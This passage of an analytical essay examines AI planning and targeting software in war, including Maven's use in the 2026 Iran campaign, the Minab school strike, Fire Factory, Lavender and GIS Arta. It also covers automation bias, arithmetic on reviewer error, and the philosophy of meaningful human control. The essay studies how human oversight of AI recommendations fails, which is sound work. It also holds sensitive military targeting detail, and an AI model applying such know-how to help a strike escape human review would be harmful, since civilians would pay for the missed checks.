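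The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that account. Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Several crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left, which the Iranian military also used. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

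The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain was in the middle of a gun battle and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but the captain gave more weight to the reports of a descending fighter.

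Teaching operators to be more sceptical of software in general would be poor training. Less trust in the machine would probably have saved the Tornado, but Flight 655 might have been saved if the crew had trusted it more. The separate causes of the two shootdowns are more useful for judging a planning tool.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 | How far it carries over to planning software |
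|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error | The software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile | The recorded flight data were correct | Strongly, since a wrong category can produce a bad plan or hide a good one |
| Display design | Not among the main findings | Operators had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing | Strongly, since a plan may show a drone's position but not that the report is ten minutes old |
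| Training | The crew had learned to trust the system and had little practice with false alarms | Under stress, crew members read the data to fit the attack they expected | Strongly, especially if exercises reward speed |
| Time pressure | About one minute, with a missile apparently approaching | Less than four minutes, during a gun battle | Partly, since planners often have longer and are seldom defending themselves |

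Planning software also gives people more to check. Each crew had to decide what one object was, but an officer reviewing a plan has to check a target, a weapon, a path, a time and everything else that must move.

### Two sums about reviewing plans

The sums in this part are illustrations with assumed numbers, not measurements of any real staff.

In the second DASH sprint, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to write three. If an officer spent two minutes reviewing each of the software's ten, the review would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three plans that they already understood when they finished. The officer could review only the top three in six minutes, but would then be trusting the software's ranking of the other seven.

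The other calculation shows how many flawed plans get through. If 70 out of 100 plans are sound, and reviewers accept all of those but miss half of the 30 flawed ones, they accept 85 plans. Of these, 15 are flawed, or about 18%.

| Sound plans | Share of flawed plans that reviewers miss | Accepted plans, per 100 proposed | Flawed share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Half | 70 sound, 15 flawed | 18% |
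| 97% | Half | 97 sound, 1.5 flawed | 1.5% |
| 97% | Nine in ten | 97 sound, 2.7 flawed | 2.7% |

The last row assumes that reviewers relax because the tool is nearly always right. Some evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even so, in this calculation, relaxed reviewers with a tool that is 97% sound accept far fewer bad plans than more careful reviewers with one that is 70% sound.

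The advantage can disappear if the better tool leads a headquarters to approve many more plans. A headquarters that handles 100 plans a day with the weaker tool lets through 15 flawed ones, while one that handles 1,000 a day with the better tool and relaxed reviewers lets through 27. Some of these flaws only delay a mission, so neither total is a count of accidents.

Blanket suspicion doesn't help, because it also leads reviewers to reject good plans. Suppose that reviewers with the weaker tool still miss half the flawed plans but now reject a fifth of the good ones instead of accepting them all. They accept 56 good plans and 15 bad ones, so the flawed share of accepted plans rises from 18% to 21%. They also reject 14 usable plans, which perhaps lets 14 targets escape. The War Zone describes similar distrust in earlier DARPA tests, where a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before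 it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An officer could write down the likely weapon and the main danger before the software's plan appears, then compare the plan with those notes. But participants in both aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched to the wrong answer. The participants who received random advice about killing had also made their own identifications first. These experiments show that forming a view first isn't enough, but not how much it helps, because none of them included a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. Writing two lines takes little time, so the habit is worth trying even though the evidence is weak.

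**Showing uncertainty.** Information about a tool's reliability seems to help people who know how to use that information. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public barely reacted to the difference. A general warning can also make people too wary, as it may have done with the Australian cadets who ignored even the correct labels.

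It would be more useful to show which part of a plan is uncertain, for example by giving the age of the drone's last position report. But software can't flag uncertainty about something it doesn't represent. The DASH tools that proposed an infrared weapon on a cloudy day had no weather data, so they had no basis for a lower confidence score. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, so longer explanations are not always better. The same research supports designs that make people check the output independently.

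**Practising without the tool.** In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. This suggests skill makes people less dependent on advice, though better participants also had fewer wrong answers to correct. In the West Point comparison, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The Tornado inquiry suggests manual practice should include false alarms as well as real threats.

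Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how many bad plans a staff misses, and CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends recording user mistakes as well as system flaws. A commander would need many planted errors for a precise estimate. If reviewers miss 20 out of 40, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The errors also need to include omissions, because a staff that only practises spotting wrong weapons may never learn to look for a missing helicopter. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that occasional errors may keep people alert, but it doesn't show that planting them in military exercises improves later performance.

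A second reviewer helps most when they have a different source of information, such as a direct line to the drone crew, and haven't heard the first reviewer's answer. Suppose 70% of recommended plans are sound, and a single reviewer approves all of those and misses half the flawed ones. About 18% of the approved plans would then be flawed. A second reviewer who also misses half the flaws, independently of the first, would cut that share to about 10%. But if both look at the same incomplete screen, they may miss the same flawed plans, which would leave the share at 18%. On the *Vincennes*, wrong reports spread through a room full of people faster than the one doubt did.

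**Independent rule checks.** Separate software can test each plan against fixed rules before anyone sees it. It could check whether the weapon suits the weather, whether the rocket's path conflicts with any known flight, and whether the units in the plan exist. Price and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, and one would have caught their assistant's imaginary armed units. If rule checks raised the share of sound plans from 70% to 90% and reviewers still missed half the flaws, about 5% of the plans they accepted would be flawed, roughly half the share with the second reviewer. The checks also keep working when people are tired. They can't detect the families in the farmhouse if nobody has entered them in the system, so the officer should use the time saved to ask the drone crew to look.

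## What has use in combat shown?

The experiments on bad recommendations used volunteers, cadets and simulations. Combat is a harder test, but armed forces publish much less about it. For each case below, the questions are what the software proposed, who approved it, how long the review took, what went right or wrong, and how outsiders know about it. The source matters because nearly every figure comes from a commander, a supplier or an anonymous official.

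### The XVIII Airborne Corps and Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for targeting, and Palantir supplies most of it. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice, adapted it for fires in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

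*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven changed targeting work. Staff used to collect the data, match weapons to targets, and request and grant permission by hand. With Maven, image-recognition models highlight objects in satellite pictures for analysts to review. The software then sends a request to the people who choose targets, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command still has to approve the strike.

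Maven also recommends plans. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out a strike, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel before ordering the attack from the same screen. Maven therefore handles both target-finding and planning, and an officer who corrects the choice of aircraft could still bomb the wrong building if the target was misidentified.

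The best-known figure about Maven comes from Probasco, who reported that the corps, with about 20 people in its cell, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". A later summary by CSET, which published Probasco's study, said that a team of 20 had done what had required a team of 2,000. That is a stronger claim, since many of the 2,000 may also have had other work. The comparison is also limited because the corps's results came from exercises and the older cell's came from a war.

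Nobody has published a measurement to support the 100-to-one staffing ratio. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used Maven, without naming them, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team studied how the system came about and did not assess its performance. The software probably did save staff, because it removed a lot of copying between systems, but the ratio is only a rough impression.

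The speed figures have similar limits. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the time needed to find, develop and attack a target fell from "days to minutes", but it doesn't separate out the time people spent checking. Army leaders also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a tractor, but it is very little to judge whether families are sheltering in a farmhouse.

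People close to the system did see its faults. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a "C". Military Times reported that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Soldiers also noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and developers improved it. All of this concerns recognising objects in pictures, where an analyst can check the machine's answer by looking at the same image. It is little evidence of whether anyone would notice a bad choice of weapon.

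Maven moved to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, when the corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, took over there, C4ISRNet reported. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said afterwards that Maven had helped to identify targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Iraqi government said that the strikes had hit its security forces and civilian sites. Moore also told Bloomberg that the command had used an exercise to try an AI tool that recommends weapons and plans of attack, and that the tool often did worse than people.

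### What officials say about Operation Epic Fury

Two years later, officials were much more confident about planning. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. On 12 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven combined intelligence into one picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that these included the direction of attack and the munitions. Palantir supplies Maven, and Stanley gave no figures for how often commanders changed the plans.

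Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Washington Post, 2026), a former senior defence official described the usual process. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The process is the same whether or not software suggested the target.

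According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long commanders spent on each target, because much of the judgement behind the strikes had probably taken place earlier, some of it years earlier. The United States had been preparing for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists. The danger was that nobody would check the targets again, and three people familiar with the process told the Post that older ones may not have received updated vetting.

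The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. According to Klare, as the campaign went on, Maven could review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and argues that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The increase in speed is plausible, but supporting the claim about rigour would require an error rate, or at least a count of the proposals that people rejected, and CSIS gives neither.

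### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, described a different tool to the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2026. It converts top secret intelligence to the lower "secret" level and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. The software does this in two or three seconds, while people needed 20 to 30 minutes. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports that a small team built it when the war began, because Iranian defences put Reaper drones and other aircraft at risk.

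The tool gives a crew information about threats but does not propose a plan, so the crew decides what to do. Conley said that it put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", so people supervise the transfers without preparing each one. That is easier to justify for a warning than for an attack, but the software could release a secret it shouldn't or leave out a missile battery the crew needs to know about, and nobody can check for either error in two seconds.

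Conley said that the command had data indicating the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The tool's speed is easy to believe, but the number of aircraft saved is his estimate, since he did not publish the data and such savings are hard to count. A crew that turns away from a missile battery may have avoided being shot down, or the battery may have been out of missiles. Iranian fire had still brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft by the time he spoke.

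### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Other counts are lower, but all include at least 150 dead, most of them children.

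The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had reached that conclusion. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school, once part of the naval base next door, as a military building. Satellite pictures show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016 and that the school had gained public entrances and a painted sports field. Reuters (2026) also reported, from two sources, that outdated data may have caused the strike. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

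Sources disagree about the part AI played. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its sources. A former official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. No public evidence shows that Maven or a language model picked out the school.

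A more cautious allegation, from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, is that staff relied on Maven for checks it didn't perform. The investigation cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter, but the headline goes well beyond the findings. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it did not. If so, this was a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't flag it.

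Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the earlier version lacked a useful check, though it doesn't prove that version was defective.

The military also missed other chances to catch the mistake. One analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike. The Decoder reported that when Bloomberg asked the DIA about the database problems, the agency did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

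CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings were part of the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. This account and the account of a missing warning could both be true if one system displayed a warning and Maven did not carry it forward.

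How to improve human control here depends on whether the officer who approved the strike saw the warning. If the officer saw it and went ahead, a better display would not have helped, and the remedy might be a rule that blocks the strike until someone checks the site again. If the officer never saw it, the warning needs to stay attached to the target through to the approval screen. The public accounts do not establish who approved the school as a target or what that person saw.

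Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can share the blame even if it did not create the bad intelligence, because it sped up decisions based on that intelligence and left fewer chances to verify it. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares the Minab strike to two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on a misidentified group of civilians in 2021. The New York Times cites an even closer parallel from 1999, when old maps led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

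The history supports Crootof, since forces have made this kind of error without modern AI. Speed may still have made a check less likely. But the wrong label went uncorrected for about ten years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry, so people in a slower campaign would have caught it only if they had used the extra time to compare the file with a recent picture. Such a picture was available, and looking at it would have taken minutes.

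Better planning software would not have helped. The missiles reached the site, so the plan was viable by the Air Force's definition. A conflict search would have found no problem with their path, and a ranking of weapons would have relied on the same false label.

The Pentagon may know much more than it has published. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but as of early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to CNN's sources. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. On 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to Secretary Hegseth about the preselected target lists and the analyst's 2019 concerns. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the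 department would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

### The September 2026 hearing

Minab was part of the background to a hearing on military AI held on 16 September by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives. Witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it and that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute, but none from the department (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

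The department's public answer to this criticism is Cooper's statement in March that people make the final decisions. That doesn't really meet the objection, because a commander could personally approve every strike and still have no time to find out whether a building had become a school. On Minab, a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident was still under investigation. The department could answer the witnesses by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they sent one back.

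In UK targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether they should (Summers, 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force. Software that plans a strike in eight seconds does not reduce the time the policy adviser needs to consult an ally. Summers argues that today's form of oversight can't continue at machine speed, and that allies should decide now which judgements to keep for people.

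### Fire Factory and Ukraine's fire-assignment software

Maven deals with both targets and plans, which makes it hard to separate bad targets from bad plans. Israel's Fire Factory is a clearer example of a planning tool. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that it starts with targets the military has already approved, calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli military official said that people vet and approve each target and each raid plan.

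An Israeli colonel told Bloomberg that work that had taken hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". This is one of the few review times any armed force has given, but the colonel did not say how much one review covers. Five minutes may be enough to check a raid by four aircraft, but in a schedule of 300 targets it allows one second per target, and the reviewer would have to trust that somebody had already checked the targets properly.

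Other Israeli software helps choose targets. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts examine each target independently. The reported 20 seconds applied to selecting people, so it doesn't show how long officers spend reviewing Fire Factory's output.

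In the war with Iran, an Israeli official counted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. Five people told the Washington Post that Israel was using Maven as well. The Post did not mention Fire Factory, so that system's role in the campaign is unknown.

Ukraine's GIS Arta works at a lower level. Drones, observers and other sources report a target's position, and the software picks out guns, mortars or other weapons within range. Journalists have compared it to a ride-hailing app. The Times of London reported in May 2022 that it had cut the time to arrange a strike from 20 minutes to one. This figure comes from wartime press reporting rather than a published trial, but it is plausible because most of the old delay came from passing messages between headquarters and batteries.

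This kind of software also lets an army spread out its guns, which protects them from return fire, and still aim several at one target. A crew still has to load and fire each gun, so somebody can refuse a mission. But choosing a gun by range doesn't establish whether a friendly drone is in the shell's path. The public descriptions focus on speed and contain little about checking that path or about who may overrule an assignment.

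### Review times and rejections

| Tool | What it proposes | Who approves | Review time made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iran | Targets, and the units and weapons to strike them | Usually a three-star commander | None |
| Special operations intelligence tool | Nothing; it sends threat information to crews | People supervise the transfers | None |
| Fire Factory | Munition loads, aircraft and schedules | Officers approve each target and raid plan | "A few more minutes" |
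| Lavender | People to attack, by officers' disputed account | Intelligence officers | About 20 seconds |
| GIS Arta | Which weapon should fire | Unclear from public accounts | None |

None of these armed forces has published how often people rejected or changed what the software proposed. Without that number, "a human decides" could describe a staff that rejects one plan in ten or one that has never rejected any. Judging how well people review the plans would also require a count of mistakes.

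Officials say a person approved every attack, and there is no public evidence that any of these tools launched one by itself. At Minab, the approval process still failed to stop a strike on a school that was clearly recognisable in satellite images. An error rate can't be calculated from this one disaster among 13,000 targets, because nobody has published a full count of the other mistakes. There is also no comparable campaign without AI, so the evidence doesn't show whether Maven made commanders more or less careful.

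Central Command's systems may already have the most useful record, a log for the school. It could show who opened the file, how long they looked at it, and whether the warning about the file's age was on the screen.

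## Is approving a machine's plan an exercise of judgement?

Exercising judgement means weighing the reasons for and against an action and comparing it with the alternatives. Even a complete log of an approval can't show whether the commander did this. Critics of recommenders point to the options that the commander never saw. Defenders reply that staffs have always chosen what commanders see. Both are right, so whether approving a plan counts as judgement depends on how closely the software resembles a staff.

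### Choosing from a list that software wrote

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools have escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that they preserve human judgement by shaping the use of force rather than carrying it out. Suppose that software finds five ways to deal with the launcher under the trees, drops three and shows the officer a rocket plan and a jet plan. One of the dropped plans was to keep watching until the launcher drove away from the farmhouse, and the software may have dropped it only because it exceeded a default time limit. The officer may choose very carefully between the rocket and the jet, but couldn't tell an investigator why they didn't wait, because the software never showed them that option.

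In *The Triage Trap*, the US Army Reserve officer Talbert (2026) distinguishes the triage trap, in which the commander never sees the other possible targets, from automation bias, in which the commander can see them. Telling people to be more sceptical helps less in the triage trap, since the one plan on the screen may be sound. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

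His evidence is mostly illustrative. In one exercise, he played on the enemy side, whose software watched a hotel's cameras. A role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit, and the software gave that camera lower priority than others with better matches. An analyst found the role-player only by rewinding the footage after another sensor had raised the alarm.

INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* argues that power increasingly comes from structuring other people's choices, for instance by steering an enemy towards predictable moves. If this works on an enemy commander, a system that recommends plans can presumably also steer its own side's commander by accident.

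A first suggestion can also narrow people's thinking when they have plenty of time. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team asked an assistant built on GPT-4o for a plan early on. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and a bad first idea from a confident senior officer might have had the same effect.

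### Staffs filter too

Division commanders have always chosen without seeing every option, because a commander and staff can typically evaluate only two or three courses of action, according to Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025). Computers have helped with this work since military decision support systems appeared in the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

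Software might even filter more fairly than people do. Farnell and Coffey, two American officers writing in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), argue that it could reduce groupthink and the habit of telling superiors what they want to hear. They say it could also keep the enemy's likely response in view when stressed planners forget it, and save hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle. They call for experiments but report no results.

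Each headquarters decides whether to use the saved hours for thinking. The brigade from the 101st Airborne Division used some of them for war-gaming. The 4th Infantry Division's higher volume of fires suggests that it used at least some of its saved time for more missions.

So filtering alone is no reason to reject software. But a staff does more than filter, and here the comparison starts to break down.

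After a year of training and working together, a planner knows that the commander won't risk a medical helicopter to save three minutes, and the commander knows the planner's habits, such as always underestimating fuel. People can also learn how a program tends to behave, but an update can change that overnight.

A commander can ask a planner what else the staff considered. Software that records its discarded plans can answer this better than a planner relying on memory, but neither can list ideas that never arose. In another War College exercise, students drafting a response to a Chinese cyberattack failed to mention Taiwan, and so did the AI. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is by design incapable of the reasoning needed in a situation without precedent. One omission by a model that is now several generations old can't support such a broad claim, especially when the students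 missed the same thing. The exercise does suggest that people and software working from the same briefing can share a blind spot. The facilitator, who had seen many earlier classes, noticed the omission.

A planner who hides a danger can lose a career or face a court martial. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that tasks can be passed down a chain of AI agents but answerability can't, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The agents' share of answerability falls on the commander who put them to work. Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" any plan they present, and to stop using the tool whenever they no longer understand the plan. This would restore much of the missing answerability, since someone would have to defend the plan aloud.

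A thesis summarised in Air University's *Mission Command* warns that delegating decisions to AI may remove the check provided by subordinates who can refuse an unethical order. A supplier can train a model to refuse some requests, but the model won't object to bombing a farmhouse if nobody has told it about signs that people live there, such as washing on the line. The Cove reminds Australian officers, "You can say no," but that advice protects fewer people if software has replaced most of those who could have refused.

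Divisions that use the same software can all make the same error at once. Suppose that each of ten divisions overlooks a certain kind of hazard 10% of the time. If their staffs err independently, an average of one division will miss it on a given day, and all ten will almost never miss it together. If all ten use the same software on the same data, they will all catch the hazard or all miss it. The average is unchanged, but all ten will miss the hazard on about one day in ten. Nichols makes this point about agents that are copies of one model, and adds that correcting one flaw can also correct every copy. Until a shared flaw is corrected, an enemy can exploit it. Talbert cites accounts of large Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons, and one side lost about half its force.

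A commander can therefore reasonably let software sort options, as staffs do. It is less reasonable to assume that the software would have warned of a danger, as an experienced officer would have.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition with two conditions, based on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, since a person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

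The first, **tracking**, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing this means asking how the system would behave in different circumstances. For example, it would have to correctly report whether children were at the target. If their presence gave the commander a reason to stop, the system would also have to change its behaviour.

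A system can score well and still fail at tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies, but researchers realised that it was doing so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

A system may also track one reason and miss another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes later work that separates immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from more distant ones. Software could follow an order to destroy a launcher quickly and still defeat the order's purpose if that purpose was to protect people nearby.

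The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The aim is to have someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm, and someone to question afterwards.

Airline pilots, for example, normally defer to an automatic avoidance system when two aircraft are about to collide, though they may override it in certain circumstances. They have no time to examine the system at that moment, so their responsibility includes checking beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. The designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

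#### A drone's orbit

Suppose the software proposes moving a drone's orbit five kilometres west for ten minutes. The relevant reasons are the need to avoid collisions and to keep watching whatever matters. Engineers can test tracking in advance by adding a helicopter to the new orbit, or an important bridge to the old one, and seeing whether the proposal changes. They can repeat this thousands of times with recorded traffic. Tracing requires an airspace officer who knows, for example, that the software can't detect unreported small drones, and who accepts responsibility for the settings.

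An officer might not need to approve every change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come from decisions made earlier and elsewhere, and that simplifying a system's surroundings can strengthen it. For example, a division could allow automatic changes only in a block of airspace that excludes crewed aircraft. This might give people more meaningful control than requiring approval from an officer who doesn't understand the tool.

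#### A rocket at the launcher

For the rocket strike, the relevant reasons include who is in the farmhouse, whether the launcher is about to fire, and whether destroying it is worth the expected harm. If a family arrived, the plan would change only if someone saw them and could still act. The software alone fails the tracking test, but the test applies to the people and the software together. They may pass if a drone crew looks again and an officer can stop the rocket. They probably fail if the officer has only 30 seconds and no contact with the crew, even though nothing fires without the officer's consent.

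Tracing is also harder to satisfy because the officer has to know what the tool leaves out, and a new model installed overnight may have made that knowledge out of date.

An approval step is a start, but it does not ensure that the approver exercises judgement. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for any recommendation that would affect weapons, and describes this as preserving meaningful human control. The design also requires a justification that the approver can trace to its sources. This may support judgement more than the approval step does, provided the approver has time to read the justification.

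The two conditions don't specify how reliable tracking must be or whose reasons count. They don't guarantee a good decision either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both. Scholars disagree about whether someone must approve each attack shortly before it happens or whether proper planning beforehand is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think earlier control can suffice in principle, but doubt that existing procedures ensure commanders understand the systems they use.

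### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes serious harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the philosopher Andreas Matthias's version of the problem as a dilemma. Because designers don't fully control machines that keep learning from experience, society must either accept that such machines will do things for which nobody is responsible, or give up their benefits. In Robert Sparrow's military version, retold in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

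Having a person approve a recommender's strike may not avoid the problem, because a gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe could easily arise. The programmers know the software's limits but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software. As a result, nobody has both the technical and the moral understanding that tracing requires.

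Some critics reply that software is a tool whose outputs are only delayed human decisions, because people chose to buy it, set its limits and use it. This argument is convincing when the harm was foreseeable. It is less convincing when the officer had no way of knowing about a fault, because responsibility for buying a poor tool is different from responsibility for a particular family's deaths.

As others point out, the problem is old. Large organisations have always spread decisions across so many people that no individual seems to blame, and the outdated file on the school at Minab went uncorrected for years before the war. This history is a reason to worry about adding a supplier, a data team and a model to the chain.

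A third reply is that institutions can close the gap with training, records and a named commander. These would help, but naming a commander doesn't give that person control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant control is unfair and may fail in court.

*Tragic Choices* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps can be a virtue, because certain decisions are tragic whatever one chooses. This argument has some appeal for an officer who must endanger either a farmhouse or a town. But the discomfort of such a choice also makes people look for another option, so an army should be slow to relieve its officers of that discomfort.

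An old philosophical story fits recommenders better. A captain tells a visitor, Jim, that all the prisoners will die unless he chooses one to be shot. On one reading, the captain bears responsibility because he set up the choice. Likewise, if an officer sees two plans and both endanger the farmhouse, whoever decided what the list would contain bears some of the responsibility. Unlike Jim, the officer can often ask for a third plan.

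Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate repeats older disputes about the nature of responsibility, so writers often talk past one another. Separating blame from other forms of responsibility helps, since a headquarters can owe an explanation for a strike that was nobody's fault.

### Does mission command survive?

Western armies teach mission command, in which a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. NATO's definition, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The idea arose in 19th-century Prussia, partly because battles had become too large and fast for one headquarters to control. The U.S. Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes detailed information flowing up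 the chain of command and short statements of intent flowing down.

Software also makes it easy to send detailed plans down the chain of command. A division that can write a complete plan for every battery in seconds will be tempted to do so, and batteries that always receive complete plans may stop thinking for themselves. People have feared this since the 1990s, when one writer predicted that mission command would die with "the last non-digital company command".

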